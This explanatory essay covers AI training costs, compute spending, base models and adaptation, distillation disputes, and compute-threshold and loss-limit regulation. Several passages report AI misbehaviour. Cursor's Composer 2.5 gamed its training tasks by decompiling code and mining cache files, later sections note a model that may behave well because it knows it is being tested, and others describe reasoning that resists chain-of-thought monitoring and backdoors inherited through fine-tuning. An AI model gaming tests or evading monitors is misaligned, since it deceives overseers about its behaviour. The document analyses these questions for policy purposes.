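Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants the same task done every year will see its cost fall sharply. A company that always offers the newest abilities will keep paying the high initial price, because each time costs fall, it moves on to harder tasks that need longer answers. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress has coincided with higher spending per question. Epoch AI also concedes that small distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so some of the apparent savings may not carry over to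 ordinary work.

### The same performance for less

Later measurements show prices falling at a rate at the high end of Epoch AI's estimate or above it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, an o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

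The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until others catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than savings in compute. Prices can also fall because a company chooses to sell at a loss. The benchmarks also leave out long office and programming tasks, where a person may have to check the result, and the cost of that checking does not fall by a factor of 13 every year.

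Magic, a small American company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its model matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Magic puts the cost of the run at about $500,000. This is in line with the cost formula, which gives roughly $300,000 for the compute Magic reports, about half the amount used to train GPT-3. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and had a lower loss than any openly available base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that it would cost more than $100 million to reach the same loss with DeepSeek's method.

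Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token so that it could compare models with different tokenizers. The saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro varied with the subject: 48 times on private code, 45 times on recent research papers and 127 times on worked mathematics problems. The saving over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematics was only 15 times. Magic wants to build models for programming and AI research, so it gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, and the savings don't apply equally to general knowledge. The open models it tested were also not the most efficient available. Magic estimates that newer models from Moonshot and Meta are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the Kimi K2 model in its comparison.

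As with DeepSeek-V3, the $500,000 and $4 million cover only the runs themselves. Magic credits its progress to the combined effect of tens of changes to the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data. It also says many ideas that helped tiny models failed on large ones, so finding the right changes took larger, more expensive experiments.

### Why total spending still rises

None of the leading companies has cut its spending by more than 90% and kept selling the same product, though a company could do so if a given level of performance costs a thirteenth as much as it did a year ago. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's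 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about $16 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026.

One reason is that lower prices increase use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. If the price of an answer falls 13-fold and people ask for 50 times as many, spending on answers almost quadruples. Customers have been willing to pay for the extra use. You and Bye estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

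Companies also reinvest their training savings in more training. A method that needs a tenth of the compute lets a developer build the same model for a tenth of the price, or a much better one for the same price. Developers usually prefer the better model because competitors are a few months behind and customers are ready to switch.

AI agents that do research may push the experiments bill up further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

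(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI agents double the amount of research labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46%, because there aren't enough chips to test many of the new ideas right away. If compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast. A company with more productive researchers therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. These figures rely on assumed exponents, but Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values.

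For now, demand for chips is also raising their price. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026, which would raise the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run from about $190 million to $240 million. Companies that need capacity at short notice pay even more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, as TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports from the company's filing. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion.

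## Who builds base models and who adapts them

Companies have a strong reason to share base models because developing one costs far more than adapting it. Suppose a base model costs $190 million to train and $1 million to adapt to one company's product. If a hundred companies each train and adapt their own, they spend $19.1 billion in total. If one company trains a base model and all hundred adapt it, the total is $290 million, or $2.9 million each. The builder can charge the others many times their share of the training cost and still leave them better off. As a result, a few companies build frontier models and a great many downstream developers adapt them.

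The example assumes that one base model suits everybody. A company with unusual needs, or one that doesn't trust its supplier, may still build its own.

### Homogenisation

In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford named these shared models "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They observed that nearly all the best language systems of the time were adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and called this trend homogenisation. Improving a base model can benefit everything built on it, but its flaws can also spread to those systems, which makes it a single point of failure.

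If any base model has a 5% chance of failing against some new attack, ten products built on base models will have an average of 0.5 failures, whether or not they share a base. The chance that all ten fail together is 5% if they share one base, but about one in ten trillion if they have ten unrelated bases. The shared-base figure assumes that adaptation never removes the flaw, an assumption several groups have tested.

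### Whether adapted models inherit flaws

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced the origin of cognitive biases in language models, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, a model choosing an allocation may pick a higher figure if the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers with and without that question, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

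The team chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions lean in opposite directions on some biases. They fine-tuned each base on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination with different random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. The scores grouped better by base model than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data. Random seeds made only a small difference.

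T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible. The main runs also used LoRA, which may preserve more of the base model's behaviour than full fine-tuning would, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Mistral.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), an earlier study of image classifiers, also found that biases tend to survive fine-tuning, even on data that doesn't contain them. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about language models, attributing bias mainly to the fine-tuning dataset and finding that correcting the base model first does little to reduce harm. These results may be compatible, since a classifier can learn a bias directly from skewed labels, while ordinary instruction data has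 little to do with anchoring and so leaves the base model's tendency in place.

Fine-tuned models may also inherit security flaws. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024), a position paper, states that at least 50% of backdoors and similar vulnerabilities pass from pretraining data to fine-tuned models. This figure combines several kinds of attack, so it is a poor guide to the risk from any particular base model.

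Models built from DeepSeek's widely used systems can inherit their censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Naseh and colleagues in which R1 avoided politically sensitive questions in several languages, and models distilled from it did the same. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a company can download such a model and pass its restrictions on to customers who don't know about them. A developer who notices the restrictions can address them with further training. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer politically sensitive questions.

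So adapted models inherit some of their base models' flaws, though not always permanently. The risk is greatest when the data used for adaptation doesn't cover the flaw and nobody tests for it.

### Renting a closed model

The simplest way to avoid paying for pretraining is to send each request to someone else's model and pay by the token. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, did this with OpenAI's models for nearly four years. This let Cursor offer users a frontier model without training one, but OpenAI controlled its access to the models.

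On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to the terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed a cutoff of 12 November and withheld its future models in the meantime.

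OpenAI let that deadline pass and announced a new agreement on 2 December, just after SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal adds protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Existing models stayed available throughout, and developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts if the cutoff had gone ahead.

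Still, Cursor spent three months not knowing whether it would keep an important supplier that is also a competitor. Cursor competes with coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each of which controls its own models (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*).

### Adapting an open-weight model

Cursor had already begun to train its own Composer models from bases other companies had pretrained. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains why. A model's parameters can hold only so much, so a model whose parameters are all devoted to software engineering can be better at it and cheaper to run. Starting from an open base also let Cursor give users a useful model quickly, which it could then specialise around how those users worked.

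For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model as Composer 1. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining, so Cursor, which adapted the model, supplied most of the compute used to train it. The announcement doesn't name the base model or give the amounts of compute, so we can't tell whether the base was small or the post-training run was very large.

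Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a data mix that emphasised code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of the later reinforcement learning, so even a company that starts from someone else's base model has a reason to keep pretraining it.

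Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two additions for the next version. One deals with a weakness of rewards that cover a whole attempt. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad step, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, barely affects the final score. Cursor corrects such steps individually:

1. Find the point where the model made the mistake.
2. Insert a short hint there, such as a list of the tools that do exist.
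3. Compute the probabilities the model gives to its next tokens with the hint in place.
4. Train the model without the hint to move its probabilities towards those.

The model serves as its own teacher, and the lesson applies only to the step that went wrong.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to reimplement it so that the program's tests pass. Composer 2.5 sometimes found workarounds. In one case it reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught these cases with automated monitoring. They matter for the homogenisation argument because Cursor's own training tasks rewarded this behaviour, so Cursor could have introduced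 new faults even if Moonshot's base model had none.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, and second on both time and cost per task. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version.

### Distillation

A company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the leading companies' terms forbid customers from building competing models this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

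The practice is tempting because the data is cheap compared with the work behind it. Assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost about $480,000. The data could replace a lot of paid expert work and some of the reinforcement learning.

But distillation does not replace pretraining in the same way, because the student must already be a capable base model. All three accused companies train their own. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models gained. Measuring that would require comparing them with versions trained without Claude's answers, which outsiders don't have.

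American companies also have this dispute with one another. OpenAI cites Musk's admission under oath in 2026 that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms on distillation. When a company sells rivals access to its model, they could use the outputs as training data. That risk and xAI's history help explain why the new Cursor agreement covers what SpaceX can do with outputs.

These routes can combine. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is right, Kimi may have gained some of its skill from Claude, and Composer 2.5 may have inherited that skill. A flaw could spread across the three companies in the same way, even if none of them shared weights with both of the others. Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but the experiments with DeepSeek's censorship show that a student can also pick up a teacher's restrictions. Sharing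 a base makes unintended copying easier. In the experiments that passed misalignment on through sequences of numbers, the method generally failed when the teacher and student had different bases.

### Returning to pretraining

Microsoft, which has sold products based on OpenAI's models for years, took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1. The first of the model's three design principles is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". Microsoft AI accepts that distillation gives a model abilities faster, but argues that it also makes the model harder to steer and less robust, which limits how far reinforcement learning can later improve it.

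The company therefore paid for the whole process. It used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to train a model that has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens and midtraining another 3.55 trillion. By the 6ND rule, this took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The team also ran design experiments that a developer adapting an existing model can skip. It trained models of increasing size to find changes that still helped as the models grew, because many improvements fade with scale.

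Microsoft describes the finished MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. This shows that a company can reach that level without deliberate distillation. Microsoft did not report a matched version trained with distillation, so the result doesn't show whether distillation would have produced a worse model. MAI-Thinking-1 is also not entirely independent of other developers, because it uses a tokenizer from OpenAI. That tokenizer fitted Microsoft's existing tools, although tokenizers trained in-house had done somewhat better.

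Cursor has moved in the same direction. While still selling Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that this model has no open-source base, is about the size of the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and should also work outside programming. Cursor's official reason is that SpaceX's chips allow it to build stronger models that are also cheaper to run (Cursor, 2026). Rush's finding about pretraining loss suggests a technical motive as well, and the dispute with OpenAI later added a commercial motive.

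This is some evidence that large application companies outgrow other companies' base models, but it hardly suggests that many will follow. Cursor gained access to a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips by joining a company that already built frontier models. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports that the partnership had released a model by July, under SpaceX's Grok name. One of the best-known adapters has become part of a builder, and the number of builders has stayed the same. Magic's $500,000 run suggests that small companies with a narrow purpose could become builders more cheaply, though only after they have paid for the research.

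### Who can repair a fault

Having few builders makes some safety work easier. If OpenAI finds that a model helps with a dangerous request, it can change the model on its own servers, and every product that calls the updated version gets the repair. It can also monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who break the rules. Researchers and regulators have only a handful of companies to persuade. But this arrangement also gives those companies a lot of power over their customers, and a faulty repair reaches all those customers at once.

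An open-weight developer can't repair released models in this way. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but copies of the old weights remain on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can train the model further for any purpose, including to remove its safety training. Protections built in during pretraining, such as the *Deep Ignorance* filters, are therefore especially valuable in an open-weight model.

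Composer also shows that a builder's safety tests may reveal little about products made from its model. Moonshot could have tested Kimi K2.5 thoroughly without learning how it would behave after Cursor's continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. An adapter that does that much training also has to do much of the safety testing, and lawmakers have to decide at what point it takes on a developer's duties.

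Despite these risks, open release lets outsiders check the builders' work. Itzhak and colleagues could swap instruction datasets only because they had the base models, the data and the training recipes. Most of the experiments on how fine-tuning erodes safety also used open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.5 and measure the model's faults, but tracing a fault to its source also requires the training data, which few companies publish.

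Open weights also limit what the builders of closed models can charge. A company that dislikes OpenAI's price or terms can adapt a model like Kimi, as Cursor did, without first spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If governments or companies stopped releasing strong open weights, they would end a supply of models that can't be withdrawn after release, but companies like Cursor would then have to rent a model from a competitor or merge with one.

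## Laws and proposed limits tied to training scale

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to regulate the few builders of frontier models while leaving alone most developers who adapt existing ones. A developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it, but nobody can test what a model does until it exists. A high threshold also exempts small companies, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour.

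Compute looked like a good guide to ability because most of it went into one large run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 and much of its progress came from that increase. Ranking models made this way by FLOP gives roughly the same order as ranking them by ability.

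### Three thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Does later training count? | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
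| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, with a definition modelled on California's | For companies with revenue above $500 million, publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm to things like public health and safety. Its developer can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

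SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, and argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar logic behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks it and learns what later laws should require.

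All three laws count compute used after pretraining, so a developer can't stay below a threshold by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each of those two stages has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over California's threshold.

But adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together wrongly treats them as equivalent. The Oxford Martin essay estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Even so, modest amounts of reinforcement learning have produced some of the largest recent gains in ability. The laws also leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, although this accounts for part of a reasoning model's ability.

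### The one-third rule

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Those duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

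DeepSeek-V3 makes a convenient example. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the line for a modification is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and by the 6ND rule a company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens to get there. Now suppose a company fine-tunes V3 on 50,000 requests and answers averaging 200 tokens each:

6 × 37 billion × 10 million = 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

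That is about 1/500,000 of the threshold, yet Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with roughly this much fine-tuning.

The rule can also miss large gains in ability. DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1, which was far better at mathematics, using only about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining took. Another company doing the same work on the published base model would probably have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

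The rule covers some companies that adapt existing models. Cursor reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 used more compute than the base model's pretraining, far above the one-third threshold. It seems right that a company doing that much of the training should be responsible for the resulting model. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first, but more will if companies keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

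Lowering the fraction wouldn't fix the rule's problem with small modifications, because a threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 50,000 examples would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including a school that wants a chatbot to use simpler words. The share of the work done by the person or company adapting the model is a reasonable basis for deciding who has to write the documentation, but a poor one for deciding whose model needs a safety test. A cheap alternative would be to repeat the original developer's safety tests after any fine-tuning and require more only if the results got worse.

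### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. These models are therefore below the threshold even with those stages counted.

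Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, though. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. If so, SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic as a company, but not to every strong model it releases. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish says that relying on the compute threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

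McCandlish argues that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that AI systems are starting to do the research that produces them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That expectation makes the proposal more credible, although outsiders can't check the comparison.

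Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would help only for a while. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Some strong models are already near or below that threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training, so its total is under 10²⁵ unless post-training added more than 3 × 10²⁴.

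Proposed international agreements face a harder problem because many of them depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps 100,000 H100 chips busy for more than a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 10,000 chips for the same time, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide.

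However, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A threshold based on a company's total R&D compute would therefore be harder to get under than one based on a single run, though it would provide little information about any particular model.

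California may rely less on the threshold in future. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations, not yet law, for baseline standards that every AI company would have to meet, with independent testing both during training and before release. Under them, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

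### A limit on pretraining loss

If better algorithms make a compute threshold ineffective, one answer is to measure the trained model instead of the compute. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

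Two models with the same loss would count the same under such a limit, even if one took fifty times as much compute to train. Loss also summarises general ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki adds that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI systems do themselves. He expects that, as loss falls, current auditing methods will get worse and models will more often recognise that they are being tested, so he wants the first limit in place before then.

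There isn't much time to negotiate. OpenAI's newest internal model had already reached a loss of 0.732 in November, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to begin at 0.70. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain estimate, the loss would fall to that level about two and a half months later. Negotiations between competitors rarely finish that quickly, though the projection could easily be wrong because the trend line was fitted to less than a year of data.

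Don't Worry About the Vase quotes support for the idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hopes the field can agree to common limits, and from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric for them. Kaplan also welcomed the publication, but he disagrees with using loss as the limit.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable despite its higher loss. Companies cannot fix this by measuring loss better, because the problem comes from training models in two stages.

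Developers could also make their loss look worse than it should to comply with a cap on loss, whereas the worry with most benchmarks is that developers will inflate their scores. 机器之心 lists several methods Kaplan thinks could raise the measured loss, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or using test text in a format the model hasn't seen. None of these would necessarily make the finished model weaker.

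Any target encourages this kind of behaviour, but training in two stages makes it unusually easy. Customers never use the base model, so a company loses nothing when the base model seems poor. To get a low score on a test of the finished model, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to detect that lie.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller base model and train it much more in the second stage, or move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Lorica notes a related problem: companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. That would happen under almost any pause, but the shift to reinforcement learning happens because the limit covers only one of two stages that can partly replace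 each other. The compute laws avoid this incentive to shift by counting compute from both stages.

More reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, where lower is better:

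| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with larger and stronger bases did better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim. To test it, Anthropic would have to give a small base much more reinforcement learning than a large one, so that both reach the same ability, and then compare their behaviour.

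Some evidence also supports Pachocki's view. OpenAI finds that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts this but replies that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors. He thinks capping pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater risk. His view seems plausible, but nobody has published the measurements that would settle the question.

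Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. The companies' published losses, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, are not directly comparable because they were also measured on different test data. Companies could largely fix these problems by measuring loss per byte on the same text, as Magic did.

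### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's score on a broad capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. This covers the model both during and after training, but most of the measurements come after the company has built it. If the finished model fails a test, the company already has it on its servers, whereas stopping at a loss limit would have prevented the company from training it.

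Anthropic's proposals therefore also cover what a company does with a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would test unreleased models with access similar to employees'. Dario Amodei has also proposed a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it for research on more capable AI. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time to do alignment research and protect its model weights.
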